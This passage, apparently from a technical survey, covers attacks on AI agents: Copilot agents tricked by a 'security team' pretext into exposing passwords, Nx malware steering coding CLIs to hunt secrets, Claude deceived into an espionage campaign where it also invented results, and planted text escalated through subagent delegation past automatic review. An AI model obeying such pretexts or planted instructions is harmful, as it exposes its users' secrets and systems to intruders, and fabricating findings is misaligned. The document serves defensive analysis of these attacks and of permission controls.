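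The agents sometimes refused requests that looked malicious. Barradell-Johns had more success when he posed as a member of the security team checking that no secrets remained on the site. An agent can't easily detect this deception, since a real security team might make the same request. Even if the agent verified that the account belonged to the security team, it could not tell whether an intruder was using the account.

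*Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) found little new in this. An outsider must first take over a licensed account, and the agent can then read only what that account can read. A ready-made agent also searches only its own site. The article recommends protecting accounts with multi-factor authentication, though that would not stop employees from misusing their own.

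According to the article, Copilot nevertheless makes an intruder's search much faster. This is the main claim that Barradell-Johns's work supports, although he gives no timings, success rates or comparison with a manual search. An agent that needs no knowledge of the company could help considerably if an intruder has a stolen account for only an hour.

### A password file that SharePoint would not open

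Besides searching faster, Barradell-Johns's team used the agent to read a file that SharePoint had blocked them from opening. The file appeared to contain passwords and was stored beside an encrypted spreadsheet of extremely sensitive information. Their account had "Restricted View" rights, which normally allow a user to read a file in the browser but not to download it. SharePoint blocked every way of opening this file in the browser as well. The agent printed its contents, and the team used the passwords to open the spreadsheet.

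SharePoint's permissions allowed the account to view the text but not to copy it. Anyone can copy text out of a chat, so the agent gave the account an ability that its owner lacked, which makes this a modest case of privilege escalation. Siu and colleagues' pairs of users and targets would not cover this case unless the permissions also specified what the user may do with each target.

Barradell-Johns had not worked out how the agent obtained the text. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests that Microsoft's search system had indexed the contents despite Excel's password protection. But it says the passwords came from the protected spreadsheet, whereas Barradell-Johns got them from the file beside it. The search index may still explain how the agent read that file, but weak Excel encryption does not, since the spreadsheet opened only with the right password.

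### Missing entries in Copilot's logs

When someone opens a SharePoint file directly, colleagues may see a new name in the file's access history, and the account's owner may see an unfamiliar file among their recent documents. The files that Barradell-Johns read through an agent appeared in neither list. When he opened another file directly in a test environment, SharePoint recorded the view.

Administrators have a separate audit log, so access to a file can be recorded even when a name is missing from the list that employees see. Microsoft says this log records who used Copilot and when, which agents were involved and what files or emails Copilot accessed, and keeps entries for 180 days by default. Barradell-Johns acknowledges that administrators can trace agents' use of files, but found that even well-prepared clients monitored little except the cost.

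However, the audit log was also incomplete for some requests. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman noticed that files Copilot summarised were sometimes missing from the log. He could cause this by having Copilot leave out the link to the file. An employee planning to take documents to a competitor could have used the same method, but Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* points out that it could also happen by accident. In either case, the permission to read the file was valid.

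Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, which scheduled a full fix for 17 August. He later learned that Bargury had disclosed it a year earlier. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but did not assign it a CVE number and told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers, explaining that they did not need to install anything. Customers might still have needed to know, because a company that relied on the log to investigate a leak could have wrongly ruled out Copilot.

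Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the fix with a request like Korman's, and the files now appeared in the log. This was a single test, but it was independent of Microsoft and Pistachio. Nothing suggests that Microsoft restored older entries. Investigators also have to search for Copilot interactions, since the log doesn't record such access as the user opening a file.

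Microsoft has had more trouble logging changes to the agents themselves. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that in September 2025 Copilot Studio failed to record some administrative actions, including changes to how agents were shared and whether they required authentication. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but logging later became unreliable again for two of the four event types Datadog had reported, and was still unreliable in March 2026. During these gaps, an intruder could have loosened an agent's settings and used the agent without leaving a dependable record of the change.

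Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) found that the administrative log covered agents made in Copilot Studio but did not yet cover SharePoint agents. That test concerned changes by administrators, so it does not contradict the earlier finding that the log records which files Copilot has read.

### What Microsoft lets companies hide

Microsoft's closest response to the search problem is Restricted Content Discovery, which an administrator can turn on for a SharePoint site. It keeps the site's files out of company-wide search and Copilot's chat without changing who can open them. According to Microsoft's *Manage access agents in SharePoint*, it also removes the ready-made agent from the site and stops people from adding the site's content to other agents.

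This setting would have denied Barradell-Johns his search tool on a protected site, but he could still have opened files there or used the site's ordinary search. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes the setting as a way to give a company time to correct its permissions. It is off by default, and on a site with more than 500,000 items it may take over a week to take full effect. Microsoft also warns that hiding too much makes Copilot's answers less accurate.

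The setting originally exempted files that a user owned or had recently used. Recent files are as useful to someone who has taken over an employee's account as they are to the employee. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that files on restricted sites would no longer appear in Copilot or company-wide search merely because the user had recently viewed, edited or shared them. It expected to finish the change in September. The notice does not mention files the user owns, so that part of the exemption may remain.

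Companies can also label sensitive files and set a policy that stops agents from using them. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, such a policy hides even a file's metadata from Copilot. But according to Microsoft's guidance on SharePoint agents, a blocked file can still appear in an answer's citations, although the agent does not use its content. If Microsoft's guidance is right, an intruder could still learn that a file with a revealing name exists.

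A more thorough control corrects the excessive permissions themselves by limiting a site to a chosen group of users, so that nobody else can open its files, with or without an agent. Microsoft has also introduced a report that shows administrators which agents have accessed SharePoint content, according to its *What's New in Security & Compliance for SharePoint*.

The ready-made agents remain, and Microsoft's *Update to agents in SharePoint* makes them the main agent on new sites, a change Microsoft expected to complete by mid-June 2026. A company with Copilot licences therefore still has to decide where it doesn't want this kind of search.

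### Nx and the tools already on developers' machines

The intruders in the Nx attack distributed malicious software that started AI coding tools on victims' computers, so they did not need to sign in to a workplace assistant.

Nx is a program that helps developers build and test JavaScript software. It had 4.6 million downloads a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). An attacker exploited a vulnerable GitHub workflow to steal the token that Nx's developers used to publish on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The attacker then used the token to publish malicious versions of Nx. These went online on 26 August 2025 and remained available for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025) of the security firm StepSecurity.

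Once installed, the malware collected GitHub and npm tokens and other secrets with ordinary code. It also searched for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, which run on a developer's machine and can read files there. If it found one, it started the tool with approval requests switched off and prompted it to list files that might be valuable. The malware then uploaded what it had collected to a public repository it created in the victim's own GitHub account.

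The operating system runs a program with the rights of the developer who starts it. The malware therefore had the developer's rights and passed them on to the AI tool, which could read the developer's files without further authorisation. Approval requests might have made the developer suspicious, but the malware could turn them off because it controlled how the tool started.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets made public and that Wiz verified over 2,000 distinct secrets. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) found 2,349 secrets in 1,079 repositories, and about half of the secrets were still valid when GitGuardian checked. The two firms examined different but overlapping samples. Neither count includes people whose computers ran the malware but failed to upload anything.

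The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted at least 480 affected accounts and over 6,700 repositories, while GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories. GitGuardian found 82,901 further secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid. Many of the first stolen tokens had remained usable for days after GitHub deleted the repositories that exposed them. According to Wiz, nearly 80% still worked on the evening of 29 August, but only about 5% did after GitHub began revoking them.

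### How often the AI tools failed

The AI tools contributed far less to the theft than the malware's ordinary code did. GitGuardian identified 366 systems on which the malware had tried to use an AI tool, but the tool wrote the requested list on only 95 (26%). Wiz reports that the tools led to successful data theft in under a quarter of cases. The tools contributed over 20,000 files to Wiz's sample, but Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in them.

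GitGuardian suggests that many of the AI tools refused the malware's requests, and Wiz's more detailed breakdown supports this only in part. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and Gemini refused a smaller share. Almost a quarter of the requests to Gemini failed because its default settings confined it to its working directory. Other attempts failed because the tool lacked valid credentials or the user had run out of credit. In many cases a tool searched only Nx's own folder, and the malware uploaded 14 or 15 harmless files.

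The directory limit protected people whose AI tool did not refuse the malware's request. It is more dependable than a refusal because it does not require the model to recognise an attack, but it can fail if a developer keeps secrets in the working directory or the malware starts the tool somewhere else.

The attackers changed their wording at least twice across versions of the malware. One version told the tool that it was carrying out an authorised security test, and Wiz found that this claim led to refusals. The same pretext had helped Barradell-Johns with SharePoint's agents, though his requests concerned one site and came from what looked like an employee. The malware, by contrast, made an unexplained request to search a whole computer and could not respond to the model's objections.

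Wiz thinks the attackers used AI because it is flexible and may avoid detection by software that looks for known malicious code. Using AI also made the attack less reliable. A newer AI tool might find more, but it might also recognise the request as malicious more often, so the low success rate in August 2025 is a poor guide to how newer tools would perform.

### From one developer to a cloud administrator

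Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an intrusion at an unnamed company where reconnaissance continued after the theft. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated the intrusion and calls the group responsible UNC6426. An employee's code editor updated an Nx plugin and ran the malware, which stole the employee's GitHub token.

Two days later, UNC6426 searched the company's GitHub environment for secrets and found the credentials of a service account. The company's cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accepted identity tokens from GitHub, much as Google Cloud did in the Gemini CLI project. UNC6426 used the service account to obtain temporary access to AWS through a role meant for automated deployment. That role had permission to create other roles, and the group used it to create one with full administrator rights.

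The escalation took less than 72 hours. With administrator access, UNC6426 searched the company's cloud storage again, copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal repositories public. The company detected the intrusion three days after it began and removed the group's access.

Google Cloud's detailed account describes a smaller role for language models than its summary, which says they automated the theft of credentials and the move to full administrative access. The malware used an AI tool to try to search the employee's computer, but Google does not say that the search found anything. Ordinary malicious code took the GitHub token, and UNC6426 used a specialised tool to extract secrets from the company's automated workflows.

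Better limits on the AI tool would therefore probably not have prevented the escalation. A GitHub token with access to fewer repositories or a deployment role that could not create administrators might have prevented it. As in the Gemini CLI project, the workflow had more permissions than it needed.

### GTG-1002

In September 2025, Anthropic found a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of intrusions.

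The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the campaign into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude Code assigned the tasks to several instances of the model. These instances used standard security programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. The operators' software kept track of the results and supplied the next task.

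People chose the targets, and Claude then searched the targets' networks, catalogued services and looked for weaknesses, often at several organisations at once. At one victim, it mapped the internal network and identified databases and systems for managing automated work. Claude also wrote and tested code to exploit weaknesses, but a human operator approved the move from searching to breaking in.

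After a break-in, Claude collected passwords and other credentials and tested which systems each one could access. This was reconnaissance too, because the credentials revealed more of the network. At a technology company, it queried databases, sorted the results by their value to an intelligence service and helped the operators decide what to take. It also kept notes so another operator could resume the work.

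Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 campaign. In its example of finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In its example of a database theft, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. In both examples, the person supplied at most about 14% of the working time, and possibly much less.

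Working time is a poor measure of control because the few minutes of human work included decisions about whether to break in, which stolen credentials to use and what data to remove. Anthropic inferred the overall percentage from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but does not explain how it weighted different kinds of task. Its claim that the attack ran largely without human intervention is plausible for the individual technical steps, but less plausible for the campaign as a whole.

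Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its work, which limited how much of the campaign they could leave to it.

### The evidence for Anthropic's account

Outsiders cannot verify most of Anthropic's account. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the conversations, and its report contains no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other companies could search for in their own logs. It also gives no evidence for attributing the campaign to China. Some of these omissions may have protected victims or the investigation.

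Security researchers criticised Anthropic's report when it appeared in November 2025. Kevin Beaumont objected to the lack of technical indicators. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more cooperation from the models than other users did. The report partly addresses Tentler's doubt, because it describes a model that often produced unreliable results and a campaign that succeeded against only a few of about 30 targets.

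Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing Claude as powerful and useful for defence, but it also made the unflattering disclosure that its safeguards had at first failed to stop the operators. It could directly see the requests made to Claude, so its account of those requests is probably more reliable than its conclusions about who sent them or what happened on systems it couldn't see.

Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and improved its detection. These measures could stop the group from using Claude through those accounts but could not revoke credentials it had already stolen. Anthropic found evidence that the operators had given other teams access to some victims' systems.

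### Whose agent and whose rights

In the SharePoint tests, the agent belonged to the company under attack and had the rights of the account Pen Test Partners were using. The company could have removed the agent, hidden the files or corrected the account's permissions. Its administrators were also best placed to notice an unusual series of questions.

The Nx malware used the victim's AI tool with the victim's rights, but on a personal computer that the company's SharePoint settings did not control. The model's provider might see the malicious request, but it would come from a legitimate customer's account. Banning that account would punish the victim and do nothing about the tokens the malware itself had collected.

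GTG-1002's operators used Claude as their own agent. It had no rights in the targets' systems until they supplied access or it helped them gain some, so it was not a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The operators deceived it about the purpose of the work. Nothing in Anthropic's report suggests that Claude could check whether a target had agreed to a security test. Such a check would have helped more than having Claude judge again whether the request sounded legitimate.

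The victims in that campaign could not change Claude's settings either. They had to rely on the security of their own systems and on Anthropic noticing what its customers were doing. A company that uses no agents may therefore still need protection from them.

### Why reconnaissance may come after escalation

Traditional accounts of hacking usually put reconnaissance first, because an intruder has to know something about a target before attacking it. In a January 2026 paper, Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi propose putting it third for "promptware", their name for malicious instructions that act through a language model much as malware acts through a computer. The instructions first reach the model, then get past its restrictions, and then get it to reveal what it can access.

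They call the second stage privilege escalation, by which they mean jailbreaking, or getting a model to do something that its training or instructions forbid. Jailbreaking does not necessarily give anyone new rights in another system. A jailbroken SharePoint agent may answer a question it had refused, but it still cannot read a file that the user's account cannot open. A model can also give an intruder new access without a jailbreak, as Meta's assistant did.

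The order makes sense for planted text because its author may know very little about the agent that will read it. With Costello's ticket, for example, the search for an agent with the right tool began only after the first agent had accepted the planted instruction.

Reconnaissance can happen both before and after privilege escalation. UNC6426 searched GitHub before it became an AWS administrator and searched cloud storage afterwards. GTG-1002's agents examined networks from outside, then used stolen credentials to look further inside. Each increase in access let the intruder search new places, so a company that watches only for scanning from outside will miss much of the reconnaissance.

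A more recent demonstration combines the search with a way to extract the results. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork exfiltrates financials and PII* reports that researchers hid instructions in a "skill", a reusable set of directions, for Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that can carry out tasks across a user's files and messages. The agent worked with the user's permissions, so it could find files in that person's Microsoft 365 account without the attacker signing in.

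Cowork normally asked for approval before sensitive actions, but it could send emails and Teams messages to its own user without asking. The user already had access to the files, but in PromptArmor's proof of concept, opening such a message could cause the user's software to contact a server the attacker controlled and leak the data.

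## Laboratory tests of the permission checks in agent software

Copilot Cowork's software asked for approval before some actions but carried out others without it. An agent's harness, the program around the model that assembles the text it reads and runs the tools it requests, determines which requests need permission. Three studies from 2026 tested harnesses and the frameworks developers use to build them.

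### Permission to use a tool and permission for one call

The hypothetical help-desk agent has a tool that reads the HR database. Giving the agent this tool settles what it can do in general, but not whether a trainee may use the tool to look up the finance director's salary. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) calls choosing the agent's tools "capability gating" and deciding whether to allow a particular request "per-call authorization". "Capability" here means a kind of action, whereas Hardy's capabilities each gave access to one object.

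Suppose an agent has a tool that changes the bank account that receives a shop's earnings. A framework can check that the tool exists and that the account number has the right format, but a request with an attacker's account number will pass both checks. The framework could reject the request only by comparing the number with the accounts the shop has approved, much as Meta needed to compare the requested email address with the one on file.

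Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, examined the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit from the payment company Stripe. He looked for code that checks the values in a model's request before the tool runs and refuses the request if they aren't authorised. None of the software does this by default. LangChain and LangGraph find the tool by name, usually check the form of the request, and then run the tool. LlamaIndex also checks the name, but if the requested tool doesn't exist, it only reports this to the model and raises no security alert. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the types of action and the rights of the access key, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount or customer the model supplies.

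Mellafe Zuvic also ran LangChain with a fixed request in place of a model's output. The request was to redirect a shop's payouts to an attacker's account in a mock payment system, and LangChain carried it out. A similar test on LlamaIndex had the same result. The finding about Stripe is based only on reading the code, and Stripe's remote server may make checks that he could not see. He attacked no live service, claims no CVE and reports no replies from the developers.

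It may be unfair to call this a flaw in the frameworks. A general-purpose framework has no list of the bank accounts a shop has approved, so someone who knows the business has to write the rule that checks them. Developers can also add a step to LangChain that waits for human approval. But a framework could block a payment tool until the developer supplies a rule, and these frameworks run it without one.

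The missing check matters only if a model makes an unauthorised request. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted text that presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, the kind a company might use for large volumes of work, attempted the action in 60% of trials on average. For 15 flagship models, the average was 19%. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini attempted it every time, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did.

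In a separate comparison of wordings for the planted text, Mistral Large attempted the action in 3% of trials when the text was a crude request, but in 46% when the text made the action seem necessary for the task.

These figures count attempts, which the test software kept from taking effect. The averages for the two groups have no confidence intervals, and the comparison of wordings used one author's test cases, each limited to a single exchange. Results also varied greatly between scenarios. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, attempted the action in 4% of trials in the Spanish version of the benchmark, but in all ten trials of a Spanish payment scenario. A company therefore can't infer from a low average that a model is safe for its own use.

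### A gate that checks the values

Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate, a program that checks each tool call against the operator's permissions before the tool runs. It uses fixed rules and no language model. It refuses any tool or restricted value that is not on the operator's lists, and any payment above a set limit. For actions that must not happen twice, it also requires a key that identifies the request. If an error occurs during the check, ScopeGate refuses the call.

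ScopeGate rejected all 48 prepared attempts to get past it. One of them had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which blocked a payment only if the amount was greater than the limit. A special value meaning "not a number" is never greater than anything, so a payment with that value as its amount passed. In another test, an attacking model received ScopeGate's reason for refusing each request. The model made 29 unauthorised attempts in 40 rounds, and all failed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in its main control test, but ten is too few to show how often it would obstruct real work.

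The lists must come from a source that no model can influence, because text that corrupts a request could otherwise corrupt the list too. This may be difficult in practice. For example, a shop that changes banks needs to update its approved account, and if it does so through an AI support agent, the protection is lost.

ScopeGate also does not fully meet the paper's definition of per-call authorization, which includes who is asking. The published algorithm compares values with one set of lists and uses the context of the request only to find the key. That is enough for payouts, because nobody should be able to send money to an unapproved account. But at the help desk, the HR officer may see salaries that the trainee may not, so a single list of permitted records would be wrong for one of them. An operator could load different lists for each user, but the software would then need a reliable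 way to identify the user.

### System, user and tool messages

Harnesses label the text in a conversation to show the model where it came from. System messages contain the developer's or operator's standing instructions, user messages contain a person's requests, and tool messages contain what a tool returned, such as a file or web page.

Model developers train their models to give system messages priority over user messages, and to treat tool messages as information rather than orders. A message's label doesn't guarantee that the model will treat it accordingly, but training gives labels enough influence that a wrong one can change what the model does.

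He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, studied harnesses that attach the wrong label themselves. They rank the levels as tool < user < system. For a piece of text c, let P(c) be the level at which it first reaches the agent, and let Pₖ(c) be its level after the harness has carried it through k rebuilt inputs. "Instruction privilege escalation" has occurred if

Pₖ(c) > P(c).

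In this definition, privilege means influence over a model. Whoever wrote the text gains access to another system only if the model then uses its tools to follow the instructions in the text, so a change of label is a step towards privilege escalation in the usual sense.

The label can change during ordinary work. A coding agent may give part of a job to a subagent, which starts with a new conversation. If the main agent has read an outsider's file and passes on a task from it, the harness presents the task to the subagent as a user message, with nothing to show that it came from a file. The outsider's text gains authority because the agent repeats it, as happened when adk-bot posted a command in Google's repository.

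Stored goals can have the same effect without a subagent. If an agent saves a goal it found in a file, the harness sends that goal back as a user message whenever the agent stops before finishing. A scheduled task can return the same way much later, when it is harder to trace to the original file. Text can even reach the system level if the agent installs a custom subagent from an outsider's files, because the harness loads the subagent's description as its standing instructions.

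He and colleagues at Nanjing University and the phone maker Honor first tried this on OpenAI's Codex. A file contained an instruction to start a server that would let outsiders control the machine. Codex inspected the server's code, recognised the danger and refused. In a second test, the planted text led Codex to delegate the same task to a subagent, which started the server.

### Results on six coding agents

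The main experiment used 13 harmful objectives, including stealing credentials, deleting a database and opening a machine to remote control. Every attack began in the files of a project that the agent was setting up. He and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts at each objective and left the harmful code readable, so the models had a chance to recognise it.

For comparison, the researchers tried three known types of attack in which the planted text stayed at the tool level. The table gives the best result of the three, followed by the success rate of attacks through delegation. The last column applies to the three products that offer automatic review, in which a model approves or blocks each action.

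| Coding agent | Model | Objectives reached at tool level, no review | Delegation, success per attempt, no review | Delegation, success per attempt, automatic review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.210 | Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Codex 0.138.0 | GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI 0.50.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 61.7% | Not offered |
| Qwen Code 0.21.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 61.7% | 59.1% |
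| Kimi 0.36.0 | Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 64.9% | Not offered |
| OpenCode 1.18.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 72.5% | Not offered |

Delegation achieved all 13 objectives on every product, with or without automatic review. An objective counted as achieved if at least one of ten tries succeeded, and the success rates for single attempts were lower. Claude Code resisted about two attempts in three. Without automatic review, every attempt it resisted failed before the text reached the user level. Across the products, attacks succeeded 97% of the time on average once the text had reached that level.

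These rates aren't a fair ranking of the products. Claude Code tended to refuse the direct instructions that worked on the others, so the researchers used a less direct approach for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most vulnerable in these tests to text at the tool level, though it never attempted the unauthorised action in Mellafe Zuvic's test.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the label. The attacks at the tool level used different wording, and a subagent starts without the surrounding text that may have made the main agent suspicious. A cleaner test would give two subagents the same task and tell only one of them that the task came from a file.

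At the system level, the results depended on whether the harm was visible to the model. When a planted subagent's standing instructions openly described the harm, Claude Code achieved none of the 13 objectives, Codex achieved 7, and OpenCode achieved all 13 without automatic review. When the harmful code was in a separate file, every product achieved all 13. These tests started with the subagent already installed. On Claude Code with automatic review on, installing it succeeded in only 46% of trials.

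He and colleagues also tested a stored goal in Codex and scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each route achieved all 13 objectives, but the researchers do not report success rates for single attempts. They tested the Codex goal and the Claude Code schedule without automatic review, because in those two cases the product did not show the returning text to the reviewing model as a user message.

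### What the harness could preserve

He et al. attribute the problem to harnesses that discard the record of where text came from. They report no responses from the vendors and do not test a fix. The obvious fix is to keep the original label whenever the harness copies text into a new conversation.

It is difficult to assign a trust level to a delegated task when the main agent writes the task in its own words, because the task may combine the user's request with something from a file. Separating the two requires attributing each instruction to its source, which Siu and colleagues acknowledge is an ideal. As a precaution, a harness could give every delegated task the lowest trust level of anything the main agent had read. But a coding agent reads files constantly, so its subagents would have to treat almost all their work as untrusted.

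A more modest fix seems feasible. The harness can identify with certainty that the main agent wrote the delegated task, so it could label the task as the agent's message rather than the user's. The label would not show whether the task came from a hostile file, but it would remove the false evidence that a person had approved it.

### Approval by a second model

Automatic review exists partly because people are unreliable reviewers. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. In automatic review, a model reads the proposed action and part of the conversation, then decides whether to allow the action. Codex's reviewer can also open relevant files, but according to He and colleagues, Claude Code's reviewer cannot inspect a script before deciding.

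In the tests, automatic review stopped every attack that stayed at the tool level, including one that had worked on Qwen Code without such review. Attacks that used delegation got past the review. In the server example, Codex's reviewer correctly rated the action as high risk but allowed it because it wrongly concluded that the user had explicitly approved it. The delegated request included a statement accepting the risk, which the user had never made.

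A report from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, describes a July 2026 test by Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov. They added hostile files to a copy of an open-source library and asked coding agents to test its security. The agents judged a harmful command safe and ran the attacker's program on the host machine without asking the user.

Khlaaf and Milanov tested four versions of Claude Code between 2.1.116 and 2.1.199, using the models Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. They also tested Codex 0.142.4 with GPT-5.5. Every test ran with automatic approval on, a setting that users of both products have to turn on themselves (The Hacker News, 2026).

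The attack was designed for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked on the other models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program.

Khlaaf and Milanov write that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they give no number of attempts or success rate, so their result can't be compared with the rates that He and colleagues measured. The attack ended once the program ran and didn't try to gain further rights or reach other machines. Even so, an outsider's program would already have the rights of the agent's process, much as the Nx malware had the rights of the developer.

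The researchers informed both companies, although the attack fell outside the companies' disclosure policies. Their report mentions no reply from either company.

The AI Now Institute concludes that the weakness cannot be fixed in the model, and advises against giving untrusted material to any agent that can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that training can't remove the weakness, but disputes that this rules out using AI for defensive work. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames combining untrusted data, command execution and sensitive access in a single process.

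Successful attacks on four models can't prove that every future model will fail. A study by He and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex resisted every attack at the tool level when the harmful code was in plain view, whereas Khlaaf and Milanov had disguised their harmful code. A model's ability to recognise danger offers some protection, but an attacker can try to defeat it.

Later tests of automatic approval have produced conflicting results. In August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code with Opus 5 to run untrusted code in three or four out of five runs of each attack variant, according to Adlam's *Claude Code Auto Mode*. Willison (2026) adds that in a few runs, automatic approval blocked Claude's own attempt to stop the harmful program. But in an evaluation Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or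 Fable 5, according to a passage Willison quotes.

The evaluation covered 72 scenarios, which Trajectory Labs had kept from Anthropic, and used the versions of Claude Code available on 17 July. Sonnet 5 had failed in the AI Now test, so either the software had improved or the scenarios did not include an attack like that one. Rehberger's runs are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they show that the zero rate in Anthropic's evaluation did not hold for every attack.

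### What a better model could change

Better models could probably reduce failures like the one Khlaaf and Milanov found. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 sometimes had enough evidence, and further training might teach a model to stop when it finds a program of doubtful origin. The flagship models in Mellafe Zuvic's test also attempted far fewer unauthorised actions than the cheaper ones.

A lower rate gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. GLM-5.2, one of the more resistant flagships, attempted the unauthorised action in 8.7% of trials. If an attacker made ten different attempts, each with an independent 8.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 60% of the time.

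Better models may not help when the harness has changed a message's label. A model that follows the priority order of system, user and tool messages more faithfully may be even more likely to obey text that the harness has wrongly presented as the user's. It can still refuse an action that is harmful whoever requests it, as Claude Code did when the planted system instructions described the harm openly. But resetting a password or changing a payout account is often legitimate, depending on who asked, and the model can't reliably tell who that was if the harness has discarded the information.

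Elad Meged of Novee Security tested three vendors' coding agents on the vendors' own repositories. He told Help Net Security (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, 2026) that the vulnerabilities lay in how the harnesses made and combined decisions about trust, and that prompt injection was only the means of delivery. For example, one part of a harness might approve a command because it looked safe, and another might publish the command's output by default. Together these decisions could disclose a secret, even though neither was wrong alone.

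A missing check on the values in a request is also a fault in the software. A better model would make fewer bad requests, but LangChain's default code would still run any it made. Mellafe Zuvic could demonstrate this without a model.

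## Mandatory access control for agents, as tested in SEAgent

In SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, the harness records where text came from, and a separate program uses that record to decide which tool calls to run. The program applies fixed rules outside the agents, so planted text can't create an exception to them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, lists SEAgent among six designs that give agents detailed permissions instead of relying on a single barrier around them.

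### Labels, a graph and rules

Before the agents start work, someone has to label every tool. Three labels describe what the tool does:

- Its object is LOCAL, EXTERNAL or PHYSICAL, depending on whether it works on the local machine, an outside service or a device such as a door lock.
- Its action is READ, WRITE or EXECUTE.
- Its sensitivity is LOW, MODERATE or HIGH, depending on how much harm it could do.

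Two more labels describe what the tool returns. The result is either GENERAL or PERSONAL, and either TRUSTED or UNFILTERED. UNFILTERED means nobody has checked the text for hostile content. Databases that agents search for background information get only these two labels. Agents are either TRUSTED or UNFILTERED, and users have no labels.

While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of users, agents, tools and databases, with an arrow for each request, message or result that passes from one to another. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against its rules. Each rule specifies a path to look for, conditions on the labels along that path, and a decision to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. SEAgent tries the most specific rules first and applies the first one that matches. If no rule matches, the tool runs.

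When SEAgent prompts a user about an action, the user can refuse it, allow it once or always allow that pattern. The last choice creates a permanent exception that takes priority over more general rules. This fits poorly with mandatory access control, which users are not supposed to be able to override, so a company that wants to prevent overrides has to write its important rules as denials. All four rules in Ji and colleagues' tests are denials, so the tests don't show how people would respond to SEAgent's prompts.

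### One rule at the help desk

The main rule against indirect prompt injection looks like this in plain notation:

- Path: tool A → any agent → tool B
- Conditions: A is EXTERNAL and UNFILTERED; B is WRITE or EXECUTE, with MODERATE or HIGH sensitivity
- Decision: deny the call to B

Suppose the help-desk agent handles tickets in a cloud service, and outsiders can file tickets by email. The tool that reads tickets is EXTERNAL and UNFILTERED. The tool that changes staff records is a WRITE tool with HIGH sensitivity. An administrator asks the agent to summarize a new ticket, in which an outsider has planted an instruction to change a restricted record.

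SEAgent lets the agent read the ticket, because no rule forbids it, and adds an arrow from the ticket tool to the agent in its graph. The agent follows the planted instruction and calls the record tool. The graph now contains a path from the ticket tool through the agent to the record tool, and the labels meet the rule's conditions, so SEAgent denies the call before the record changes.

This decision does not depend on whether the administrator has the right to change the record. In the ServiceNow demonstration, by contrast, the access lists allowed the copying because the administrator had the necessary rights. This rule would still have let the agent read the restricted ticket, but should have stopped it from writing the contents into the attacker's ticket.

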